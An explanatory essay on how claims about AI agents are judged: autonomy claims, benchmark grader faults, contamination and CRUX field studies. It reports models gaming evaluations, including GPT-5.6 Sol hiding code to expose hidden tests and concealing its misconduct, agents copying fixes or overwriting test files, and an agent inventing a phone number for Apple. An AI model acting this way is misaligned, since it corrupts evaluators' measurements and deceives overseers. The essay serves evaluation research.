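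According to *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), Lin later explained that he had let the agents leave small errors in the code for a while because requiring every version to build would have slowed them down. At their busiest, the agents saved thousands of versions an hour, so 100 versions might cover only a few minutes. The check by embedding-shapes showed that the published code was broken, but it was much weaker evidence that the browser had never run.

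Carlini's compiler passed 99% of the tests in most of the suites he used, and it could compile the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. But Carlini warns that passing tests can make unfinished software look finished. The programs his compiler produces run less efficiently than GCC's, even when GCC runs with all its optimisations turned off. When he tried to fix such limitations, new features and repairs often broke things that had worked.

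### Autonomy during the run and between runs

An agent can work without help during a run and still depend heavily on people's work beforehand. Lin told Willison that people could stop the browser agents but not steer them once they had their instructions. But Lin also writes that getting the agents to cooperate and stay focused took "extensive experimentation" with their prompts, and he thinks the prompts mattered more than the scaffold or the models. If an engineer rewrites the prompt after a disappointing run, the next run may need no help, partly because the new prompt contains the correction.

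Fortune (2026) reported that Cursor's researchers had found that an AI system could, for the most part, keep going for days without drifting from its task. According to Lin's own, slightly less favourable account, the system still needs occasional fresh starts to combat drift.

Carlini describes his agents as working "without active human intervention", and he didn't write the compiler's code for them, but he did change their setup during the project. When the agents began compiling the Linux kernel, all 16 kept hitting the same bug, fixing it and overwriting one another's work. Carlini wrote a new test harness that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and only a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault probably lay in that selection, and the harness could narrow it down, so each agent could work on a different bug. Near the end, when new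 features kept breaking old ones, he added stricter automatic checks.

This help is easy to overlook because none of it ends up in the finished compiler. But without it, 15 of the 16 agents would have contributed little at the hardest stage, so Kapoor and colleagues list the compiler among projects that had human intervention.

As the story spread, some coverage dropped the qualification that the agents had worked mostly, not entirely, on their own. According to the subtitle reproduced in *Building a c compiler with a team of parallel claudes* (skybrian, 2026), Anthropic set the agents to work "and then (mostly) walked away". InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) kept the qualification in its headline. Analytics Vidhya's *Claude Agents Just Built a Fully Functioning C Compiler* dropped it and credited the agents with "Zero Human Input",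 although Carlini says most of his effort went into designing tests and feedback for them.

Faulkner is the most direct about human help. He spent a couple of hours planning vinext's architecture with Claude, then gave Claude one task at a time over more than 800 sessions. Some of Claude's work was wrong, and Faulkner decided what to build next and when to abandon an approach. He opens by crediting "one engineer and an AI model", which is accurate but gives little idea of how much the engineer did.

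### What "from scratch" leaves out

All three developers say "from scratch" but mean different things. Carlini's meaning is the strictest, since his agents had no internet access and used no outside code except Rust's standard library, which comes with the language. Even so, Claude had probably learned from public compilers during training, and GCC was available to show whether a file compiled correctly.

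Cursor's agents had more freedom. They wrote much of the browser's engine themselves but used existing software for drawing graphics, shaping text and arranging items on a page. One agent added QuickJS, a ready-made program for running JavaScript, so it wouldn't have to wait for the agents that were writing a new one. Lin says he never told the agents which parts to write themselves, and that they should have written some of the borrowed parts.

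Faulkner uses "from scratch" to mean that vinext doesn't run on top of Next.js, but it does run on Vite, which he says "handles the hard parts". He credits the project's success to thorough documentation, an extensive test suite, Vite and a capable model. He says it would not have worked nearly as well if any one of them had been missing.

Nobody calls programmers' work fake because they rely on libraries, read standards and copy tests, so it would be unfair to hold agents to a stricter standard. But this borrowed material limits what one can infer about other projects. A browser, a compiler and a copy of Next.js all have detailed specifications, many public examples and a quick way to check whether code is right. Most companies that want new software have a vague idea of what it should do and no tests. Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, reports that the compiler expert Chris Lattner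 was generally impressed by the code and expects design to become more important as AI takes over implementation.

### The price of a successful run

The prices in these announcements cover model use but not people's time. Faulkner's $1,100 covered the tokens for a week in which he was also working. If his time cost Cloudflare $4,000 (an assumed figure), it would make up nearly four-fifths of the total. Carlini says his $20,000 is a fraction of what it would have cost him to write the compiler himself, and he is very likely right. But his figure leaves out his work on the tests and his earlier attempts at the project with previous Claude models.

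Google's $916.92 is the price of one run. Suppose, as an invented example, that its engineers spent $20,000 worth of time on the team of agents and that three runs failed before the fourth succeeded. The first operating system would then have cost about $23,700, or 26 times the advertised price. A second project using the same team of agents would cost about $3,700 if it also took four runs, and $917 if the first run succeeded.

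An advertised price can therefore be a fair guide to what later users will pay, but a poor guide to the cost of building a similar system. Google tells subscribers to buy extra credits because a couple of tasks, or even part of one, will use up their weekly allowance.

Whether a low price is good value also depends on the alternatives. GCC is free and produces faster programs than Carlini's compiler, so Carlini's would be a bad purchase at any price. But he built it to test what agents could barely manage, not for people to use, and $20,000 may have been good value for that test. Cloudflare does want people to use vinext, so its full cost includes finding and repairing the security flaws, and outside companies did some of that work.

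### Claude's part in an enzyme discovery

Dividing the credit is harder in science, where an agent's contribution may be a single observation. Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (23 September 2026) that Claude had "autonomously discovered" the system with "only high-level direction from our scientists". The enzymes are reverse transcriptases, which copy RNA into DNA. An agent had noticed an unusual series of repeated DNA sequences next to the gene for one of these enzymes in viruses that infect bacteria. Similar repeats in bacteria led scientists to CRISPR, now the basis of widely used gene-editing tools.

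People chose the type of enzyme and gave the agents five examples. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 agents then searched for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 enzymes and narrowed them to the 20 most interesting. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues cite run logs as evidence that Claude found the repeats by reading the DNA directly. Nobody has yet established what the system does or shown that it can edit genes.

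Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said he had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times, reports that he and his colleagues had known about the repeats for more than a year. They had not published the finding, but they had used Claude in their work and shared drafts and data with it. Mestre worries that Anthropic used that material to train later models. Anthropic replied that it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations, that its biologists have no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system.

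NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that Anthropic acknowledged that earlier research had identified the enzyme. Anthropic credits Claude with recognising the repeats and what they might mean, but Mestre says his group had already done that.

Who noticed the repeats first and whether Claude found them by itself are separate questions. If Claude had never seen Mestre's work, its discovery would be good evidence of what agents can do, even though a person noticed the repeats earlier, but it would be much less impressive if Claude had learned about them from his drafts. The word "autonomous" could describe either case, because neither required human help during the search.

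The evidence for a leak is circumstantial. Mestre doubts that the agents could have found such rare enzymes so quickly by themselves, and he was struck that they chose the same 2022 experiment his group had analysed. But an independent researcher might well have chosen it too, since it recorded the RNA that these viruses produce during an infection, and Mestre accepts that this could be a coincidence. The run logs can't settle the question because they record what Claude did during the search, not what it had learned in training. An outside examiner with access to the training data could look for Mestre's drafts. Another test would be to repeat the search with an older model that finished training before he shared them, but that model might fail simply because it is weaker.

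## Scoring errors that more runs do not remove

Faulty scoring biases a benchmark score, and extra runs make the score more precise without removing the bias. The tests may reject correct work or accept bad work, and the agent may find the answer somewhere instead of working it out.

### How a faulty grader shifts the success rate

Suppose an agent truly succeeds in 30% of its runs. The grader, the part of the test harness that decides whether each run succeeded, wrongly passes 10% of the failures and wrongly rejects 5% of the successes. The reported success rate is then

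0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.355

or 35.5%. More runs only narrow the confidence interval around this wrong figure.

| Runs | Typical 95% interval | Includes the true rate of 30%? |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 26% to 45% | Yes |
| 1,000 | 32.5% to 38.5% | No |
| 10,000 | 34.6% to 36.4% | No |

In general, if the grader passes a share a of the failures and rejects a share b of the successes, an agent with a true success rate of p gets a reported rate of

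a + p(1 − a − b)

With this grader, an agent that always fails scores 10% and an agent that always succeeds scores 95%. Scores are too high for agents with a true success rate below two-thirds and too low for those above it. A ten-point gap between two agents shrinks to 8.5 points, but the better agent still scores higher.

That holds only if the grader makes the same mistakes for both agents. Suppose a rival also succeeds 30% of the time, but its failures look more convincing and the grader passes 20% of them. The rival will score 42.5%, seven points more than the first agent, even though both succeed equally often.

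Let a be the fraction of failed runs that the grader passes, and b the fraction of successful runs that it fails. An evaluator who knows a and b can correct the reported success rate by subtracting a and dividing the result by 1 − a − b. To estimate a and b, people have to check the grader's decisions. If they check 50 runs that truly failed and find that the grader passed five, the exact 95% interval for a is 3% to 22%. The agent's true success rate could then be anywhere from about 19% to 35%, even with unlimited runs and b known exactly. Only checking more of the grader's decisions would narrow that range.

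### Tests that reject correct code

Scores on SWE-bench Verified vary by a few points between runs, but the benchmark also has faults that affect every run. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench and keeping 500. The agent sees a description of the problem and the project's code, but not the tests that will grade its solution.

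In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. Its model o3 had not solved these problems consistently in 64 attempts at each. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in at least 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

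In 49 of the 82 problems, the tests require details that a correct solution doesn't need. For example, the tests for a problem from pylint, a tool that checks code for errors, import a function named "get_annotation". The description never mentions that name, so an agent that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. In another 26 problems, the tests check for things the description leaves out. A problem from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but its tests cover three because the original programmer fixed all three at once.

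An agent that never guesses the name "get_annotation" will fail the pylint problem in all 64 runs. The exact interval for its success rate would be 0% to 6%, which precisely measures how often it guesses the name.

OpenAI's audit found faults in 59.4% of the SWE-bench Verified problems it covered, but the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower. OpenAI chose problems that a strong model often failed, and unfair tests are likely to be more common among those. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark, which is a minimum because the audit didn't cover 362 of the problems.

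The audit was also likely to miss tests that accept incorrect code, because o3 would usually have passed those problems. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that found such false passes on 5.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified.

OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, but withdrew that advice in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 of them broken. Separately, software engineers, working five to a task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of tasks are broken. Unlike the 59.4%, that is a share of the whole benchmark, although the 445 tasks that the filter passed did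 not get the same close review.

The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task would have to pass about a third of the broken ones to reach 80.3%. Some broken tasks have tests so incomplete that a partial fix passes, but the engineers gave this as the main fault for only 9.4% of the benchmark, which is probably too few to explain the score. The top-scoring model probably also passed tasks whose tests require something the description doesn't mention, perhaps by guessing well or because it had access to the answer.

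### Exposure to the answers

SWE-bench uses open-source projects, so its problems and the programmers' fixes are on the internet, where AI developers collect training text. Researchers call this kind of exposure "contamination".

OpenAI first noticed signs of training data contamination in its own models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. The tests for one of them, from Django, require a parameter named "edit_only" that isn't explicitly mentioned in the problem description. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the point that Django might have added this parameter around version 4.1.

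OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every problem, over 15 turns each, to see what they could reproduce. A version of GPT-5.2 gave the exact fix for one problem after seeing a short part of the problem's description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a problem and its fix from the problem's ID.

This is good evidence that all three models had seen some of the answers in training, but it doesn't show how much that raised their scores. OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 problems each model could reproduce. It says models do better on problems they have seen, but gives no figures. GPT-5 had the answers while it questioned the models, so it could have given hints, though OpenAI used another model to check for that.

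Repeating the test does not correct for contamination, because a model that has memorised a fix can produce it in every run. Memorised answers can also make an agent look more reliable, because they raise pass^k, the chance that all k runs succeed.

An agent can also look up an answer during a run. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' saved histories. The software vendor Hyrax (2026) describes an audit in which Cursor used an agent to read run logs from the benchmark. Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix from the project's history or the web in 63% of its successes. When Cursor blocked both routes, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

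Retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 points of the original score, but blocking them lowered the score by only 14 points. The model could apparently solve most of those problems without looking up the fixes, or had memorised the answers. So the fact that an agent looked up an answer doesn't prove that it couldn't have found it unaided.

### Cheating and the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rates agents by their time horizon. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long human experts need for each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly by paying people to do them. The tasks are mainly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts a lower chance of success on tasks that take humans longer. The 50% time horizon is the human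 time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

The curve has the form

1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon and s sets how steeply success falls. If h is two hours and s is 1, the agent has a predicted 80% chance on a half-hour task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour task. A two-hour time horizon therefore describes how difficult a task the agent can manage, not how long it can work alone.

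The curve can cause errors because it assumes that every tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored the runs in which the agent cheated.

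| Runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR defines cheating as raising a score by exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids. In its trial submissions for one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold.

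The rule for scoring runs in which an agent cheats can greatly change its measured success rate. Suppose an agent attempts a long task ten times. It succeeds without cheating in three runs, fails without cheating in three and cheats in four. Its success rate is 30% if the evaluator counts the cheating runs as failures, 50% if the evaluator leaves them out and 70% if the evaluator counts them as successes.

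None of the three rules is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure can understate an agent's ability, because the agent might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut had been closed. Excluding those runs can overstate it, if the agent cheats mainly on tasks it can't do. Excluding them also left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. Counting cheating as success gives the agent credit for breaking the test, and the resulting 270 hours is far above the 16 hours beyond which METR considers its tasks unreliable.

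METR does not regard any of the figures as a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI had to approve METR's post, although METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

Models differ greatly in how often they cheat. On the Center for AI Safety's CheatBench, rates ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. A test that misses some cheating will therefore inflate some agents' scores more than others', just as the grader in the earlier example favoured the agent whose failures looked convincing.

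### Code that passes the tests but would not be accepted

A solution that passes fair tests without cheating may still be code that nobody wants to use. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 solutions that five AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified problems. Most of these solutions had passed the tests, and METR did not tell the maintainers which solutions came from AI.

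METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written fixes that their projects had accepted in the past. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this baseline, so if the maintainers would accept a model's solutions to 34% of the problems, its adjusted score is 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the models scored 24 points lower on average with the maintainers than on the automated tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests. Some were badly written or did not follow the project's conventions, but others failed to fix the original problem or broke something else in the program.

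The choice of grader made an even larger difference to the time horizon. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes when its work was graded by the tests and about 8 minutes when it was graded by the maintainers. Neither figure is precise, because SWE-bench problems cover a narrow range of lengths.

METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The models had one attempt at each problem, whereas a human programmer would usually get comments and revise. The maintainers worked without their usual automatic checks and may have recognised some of the old human fixes. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current agents may do better.

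METR also checked for the opposite error by showing the maintainers 31 solutions that had failed the tests. The tests had wrongly rejected valid code on only one of 27 problems. An unfair test changes the result only when the solution is otherwise correct, and many of the failed solutions were probably just wrong, so this may be consistent with OpenAI's finding of 82 problems with serious faults. The 31 solutions were not a random sample, and the exact confidence interval for one in 27 extends to 19%.

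METR has since added tasks that require more judgement. In its November 2026 update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues developed the Agentic Benchmark Checklist to help people find such faults in benchmarks for agents. It has three parts:

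- **Task validity:** an agent should be able to complete a task if, and only if, it has the ability that the task is meant to measure.
- **Outcome validity:** the grader should pass a run if, and only if, the agent completed the task.
- **Reporting:** developers should publish their data and test harness, compare agents with suitable baselines, and estimate the effect of any faults they can't remove.

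They applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found problems with task validity in seven, outcome validity in seven and reporting in all ten. The table lists some of the faults they measured.

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Some tasks are impossible by design, and doing nothing counts as success | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer | Agents can overwrite the test files | An agent can score 100% without solving any tasks |
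| KernelBench | The tests vary the numbers in the data but not its shape or layout | Scores about 31 points too high |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites changed after the benchmark's release | One agent's score 28 points too low |

The do-nothing agent outperformed a real agent built on GPT-4o, which scored 35% on the same airline tasks. Testing a do-nothing agent takes almost no effort, and it would have exposed the fault before anyone published a score.

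The checklist also recommends doing pilot runs, then examining surprising results. While revising CVE-Bench, a test of hacking skills, Zhu and colleagues noticed that agents consistently succeeded at one type of attack. The agents were supposed to make a web application contact a forbidden server, but they could contact it themselves. Closing this shortcut lowered the agents' success rates by 10%.

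*Automating ML for Science* (2026), a benchmark in which agents try to improve on published scientific results, shows how developers can apply the checklist. Pilot runs revealed shortcuts, so the final version keeps the test data away from the agent being tested and uses a separate agent to calculate the score. Another agent reads every run log for signs of cheating, and the researchers checked its decisions against human judgement.

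Following the checklist doesn't guarantee sound tests. One item on it is having people verify the tests. Three engineers had done this for every problem in SWE-bench Verified, but at least 82 faulty problems remained.

### What run logs reveal and miss

Run logs can show shortcuts that can't be seen from the score, such as an agent opening a file that contains the answer. METR uses language models, keyword searches and human readers to look for cheating in its logs. Several reviewers then check the suspicious runs and decide whether to change the scores. Logs can also reveal faulty tests. If many different solutions to one problem all fail because a function has the wrong name, the test is probably at fault.

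Reviewers can't expect to find every problem in an agent's logs. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a long task's logs can contain hundreds of millions of tokens, too many for people to read thoroughly. In their experiment, an agent submitting an iPhone app to Apple made up a phone number, and the researchers noticed only in a later round of review. They released the logs so that others could look for anything else they had missed.

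Missed cheating also biases the success rate. If an agent gets a false success by cheating in 20% of its runs and reviewers catch 80% of these, 4% of its runs will still wrongly count as successes.

Contamination may leave no trace in a log, because a model that has memorised a fix doesn't need to open a file or search the web. GPT-5.2's comment about Django 4.1 was a clue, but another model might have written the same code without explaining where it came from.

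Models may also learn to hide their cheating. Mantas Mazeika of the Center for AI Safety told IT Brew that training can teach models to evade the systems that monitor them. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct, which included attempts to conceal what it had done. METR would be more concerned if a future model showed far less misconduct, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. If reviewers find less cheating in the next model's logs, they will need other evidence to confirm that it cheats less.

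## When a single run is good evidence

One successful run can disprove the claim that AI agents cannot do a task, provided the success is real. A small sample can therefore be good evidence when a task is too long or expensive to repeat, although a single run is almost no help in estimating how often the agent succeeds.

### What one success or failure can disprove

"No agent can do this" is a claim about every possible run, so one successful run refutes it. The interval for one success in one run is very wide, from 2.5% to 100%, but it doesn't include zero.

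One success shows that an agent can do a task, but failures are much weaker evidence that it can't. An agent that has failed many times might still succeed with clearer instructions, a larger budget or a better scaffold. One failure can disprove only a claim that an agent always succeeds or never makes a particular mistake. For example, if a company says its shop agent never sells below cost, one sale below cost disproves the claim.

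Hidden attempts do less damage to a claim that an agent can do a task than to a claim about how often it succeeds. Even if a company hides 49 failures, its agent has still done the task once. How well that success was checked matters more. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is only a 10% chance that an agent can do a task, and that if it can, it will succeed in 30% of runs. The agent makes one attempt, and a grader who never rejects a real success passes the attempt.

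| Share of failed runs the grader wrongly passes | Sceptic's new probability that the agent can do the task | Chance of at least one false success in ten failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 43% | 40% |
| 1% | 77% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 97% | 1% |

One success should convince a sceptic that the agent can do the task if the grader is very reliable. If the grader is poor, the sceptic should still doubt the agent. Hidden attempts also become a serious problem again, because an agent that can't do the task will probably be passed by mistake if it makes enough attempts.

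Peer review is an unreliable way to grade AI-written research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has twice had two committees review the same papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. An AI system can also write papers cheaply, so its developer can submit many and announce only the acceptances. Kirgis and colleagues describe a case in which a system called AI Scientist-v2 had three papers under review at a workshop and one scored above the acceptance threshold.

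### The argument for small samples

Repeating a long task is often impractical. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $1,000 and ten days on one run in which an agent published an iPhone app. A hundred such runs would cost about $100,000 and, done one after another, would take almost three years, by which time the model would be long out of date. Running them all at once would send Apple's reviewers a hundred test apps. Carlini's C compiler cost $20,000, so a hundred runs of that project would cost $2 million.

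Kapoor and colleagues also argue that the tasks people can easily repeat are unrepresentative. A benchmark needs tasks that a computer can grade, and developers can train their models on tasks of the same kind. Harbor, for example, is a platform for both testing and training agents. Scores can therefore rise faster than agents improve at messier work, such as dealing with an official who asks for another form.

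Benchmarks can underrate agents too. An agent that could do a task may fail because a website shows it a CAPTCHA or limits how many requests it can make. A person can easily help an agent past such obstacles in a single run, but not in hundreds. Faults in the setup are also easier to fix for a single run. When a new agent exposes a fault in a benchmark, the benchmark's developers have to fix it and retest the older agents to keep the scores comparable. Someone preparing a single long run can find many of the faults in a trial run and fix them before starting.

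The main argument for studying the best case is that early warning gives people time to prepare. App Store spam shows how a low average can hide a real problem. Suppose an agent can develop and submit an app for $25, roughly the cost in the study by Kapoor and colleagues, but Apple approves only one submission in five. If someone dealt with Apple's identity checks, a spammer who submitted 1,000 apps would get 200 published for $25,000, or $125 each, even though a 20% success rate would look poor on a leaderboard. Spammers can ignore their failures, so Apple needs to know that success is possible and what it costs well before the average agent becomes reliable.

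This argument is strongest when someone can profit from occasional successes. But an early warning is also a forecast, and one success doesn't show how soon, if ever, the ability will become common. To learn how far to trust such warnings, researchers would need to check a few years later how many came true. Rerunning the same task wouldn't show whether a warning came true, because by then the internet may contain instructions for it, perhaps including the logs of the first attempt.

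### Checking that the agent did the work

A published success is convincing only if someone independent has verified it, readers know how much help the agent had, and the agent didn't copy the answer.

The best verifier is someone with no stake in the result and a clear standard to apply. The standard must also match the claim. Apple's approval shows that an app is good enough for the App Store, but an app can meet that standard without being good.

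An agent may succeed at a task only with human help. Kapoor and colleagues describe a project by Dimitris Papailiopoulos and others in which two coding agents tried to train a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to work as a general-purpose computer. Both agents failed when they worked alone, and produced solutions that cheated. One of them, Claude Code, succeeded when a person guided it, and the network it trained could do calculations that were not in its training data.

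How much copying matters depends on the claim. If an agent found the code for a simple app online and reused it, the run would no longer be good evidence of programming skill. The reuse would matter much less for a claim that agents can get apps through Apple's review, because a spammer could reuse code too.

### An app on the App Store

The app study was the first from CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), which researchers from universities, companies, non-profits and government set up to run open-world evaluations regularly. They chose a simple app because they mainly wanted to know whether an agent could handle the paperwork of publishing it. A developer has to obtain digital certificates, put a privacy policy online, answer Apple's questionnaires, upload screenshots and deal with any objections from its reviewers.

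The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold for long tasks. It had full control of a virtual Mac and its own email, GitHub and Apple developer accounts. Kapoor and colleagues told the agent that they were testing it and would count unnecessary requests for help, but that it could freely ask a person to solve things like CAPTCHAs. Setup took about eight hours of people's time and $50 in model fees. Two dry runs, which stopped before submission, exposed bugs in the scaffold that the researchers fixed.

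In the real run, the agent took about 45 minutes to build a breathing-exercise app, publish the privacy policy, complete the forms and submit the app. Apple approved it ten days later. The agent had met the main criterion for success, getting the app published.

Development and submission cost $25. Almost all of the remaining $975 or so was spent checking whether Apple had replied, because the researchers had set the agent to wake up every five minutes. Partway through, without being prompted to save money, the agent began giving these checks to subagents and keeping shorter notes, which reduced the cost from $35 an hour to $3. At the original rate, ten days of checking would have cost $8,400.

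The published app has a sound switch that does nothing, and its App Store page has a screenshot with obvious formatting errors. The researchers at first missed the made-up phone number that the agent gave Apple, which was of a kind reserved for fiction. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues describe how a score that records only success or failure can conceal harmful actions along the way, and the phone number is a good example.

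This run disproves the claim that agents can't get an app into the App Store with occasional help. It doesn't show that an agent can respond to a rejection, because Apple's reviewers raised no substantive objections. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that it also doesn't show how often the agent would succeed. Still, they found the result worrying enough to notify Apple's security team four weeks before publishing it.

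They also warn against using such studies to rank agents. Suppose one agent has a 60% success rate and another has 40%, and each gets one run. If only one of them succeeds, there is a 31% chance that it is the weaker agent.

### Five interventions, one of them "avoidable"

People intervened five times during the app study, but Kapoor and colleagues classify only one of these as avoidable. The number of failures depends on whether "the agent" means the model alone or the model with its scaffold, and the table lists both counts in that order.

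| What people did | Reason | Model failed? | Model or scaffold failed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved a two-factor login | Apple blocks simulated clicks on such prompts | No | No |
| Logged in to the developer account | Apple's rules | No | No |
| Told the agent to ask before publishing | Apple's rules | No | No |
| Restarted OpenClaw after a crash | Fault in the scaffold | No | Yes |
| Helped when the agent couldn't find its login details | The agent had lost track of them | Yes | Yes |
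| **Total** | | **1** | **2** |

All five interventions matter to someone who wants an agent to work unattended, because each one involved a person. An accurate account of the same run could therefore report one, two or five interventions.

Kapoor and colleagues left themselves less room to judge the agent favourably by deciding in advance to separate obstacles such as Apple's rules from the agent's own limitations. But they could only assign an event to a category after it happened. The three interventions due to Apple's rules are easy to classify, since any agent would have faced the same rules. The crash is harder to classify, and they acknowledge that blaming the infrastructure is a judgement call. Their choice is sensible for measuring what Claude can do, but a customer who used Claude in OpenClaw would have had to restart it too.

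Kapoor and colleagues describe the lost login details more generously. When the agent asked for help, a team member suggested reusing the details it already had. The agent then found a saved access key and went back to checking the app's status. Because the agent could use the key once it found it, they call this a memory-management issue and not a "capability gap". But keeping track of passwords and files is part of a ten-day job, so an agent that loses them should not get much credit for knowing how to use them.

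Counting interventions also rewards the wrong behaviour. The agent invented a phone number, which didn't count as an intervention. Asking for a real one would have been better behaviour, but it would have raised the count. The researchers suspect that telling the agent they would count its requests may have encouraged it to invent the number. In their essay on the study, Kapoor and colleagues count two errors, the lost login details and the phone number, which is a fairer summary than one avoidable intervention.

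The main finding stands because the agent still got the app published, but the five interventions affect the claim that it came very close to doing the job alone. Readers can judge that claim because the researchers described every intervention. Google, for example, did not do this for its operating system.

### Two unpublished research questions

CRUX has completed several experiments, according to Princeton University. In the one on AI research, Kirgis and colleagues wanted questions whose answers an agent couldn't find online, so they chose two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public. They gave an agent the main question from each paper, and the papers' authors graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

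The first question was whether changing a language model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can control separate personality traits. The second was how to build an alarm that detects when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate on new data. Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw and had $3,000 for model fees, credits for renting processors, and full access to the web. The agents had five days, which the researchers later extended to six.

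The authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personality paper got a 2 and the alarm paper a 1. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the alarm paper, objected that the agent had concluded that no signal from inside the model could work after a few had failed. David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, criticised its hand-picked traits and said its measure of personality might be circular, because it counted the kinds of words on which the agent had trained the model.

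The agents did much better at the engineering. They repaired crashing computers, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Before the study, most of the collaborators surveyed expected an agent to get stuck in errors it couldn't resolve, but people had to fix only one technical fault, a bug in OpenClaw. The two rejected papers are therefore also good evidence that agents can do the engineering for an AI research project with very little help.

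The agents were worse at deciding what to do next. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both could ask a subagent to review their drafts, and it never recommended acceptance. They responded mainly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again with a better idea. Both finished with more than half of their budget for model fees unspent and submitted papers over the page limit.

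### How much the two rejections show

Two rejections in two runs give an exact 95% interval of 0% to 84% for the chance of acceptance, so the count alone is very weak evidence that agents can't do such research. The evidence is stronger because neither paper was close to acceptance, even though people had fixed the bug, given the agents an extra day and asked them to rewrite their papers more clearly. A failure despite such help is more informative than a failure without it, although the same help would have made a success less impressive.

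The unspent money also makes it less likely that a larger budget would have saved the papers. The agents had already stopped looking for new approaches, so more time was less likely to help them than it would a person. Kirgis and colleagues had chosen Opus 4.8 because it did best in early trials. They say their results come from five runs (two trials, the two main runs and a later check), but this leaves out at least one early trial with GPT-5.3 Codex, which couldn't use OpenClaw effectively. Leaving out a failed trial would be a serious fault if they were claiming success, but they are reporting failures, so the omission only makes their count too low.

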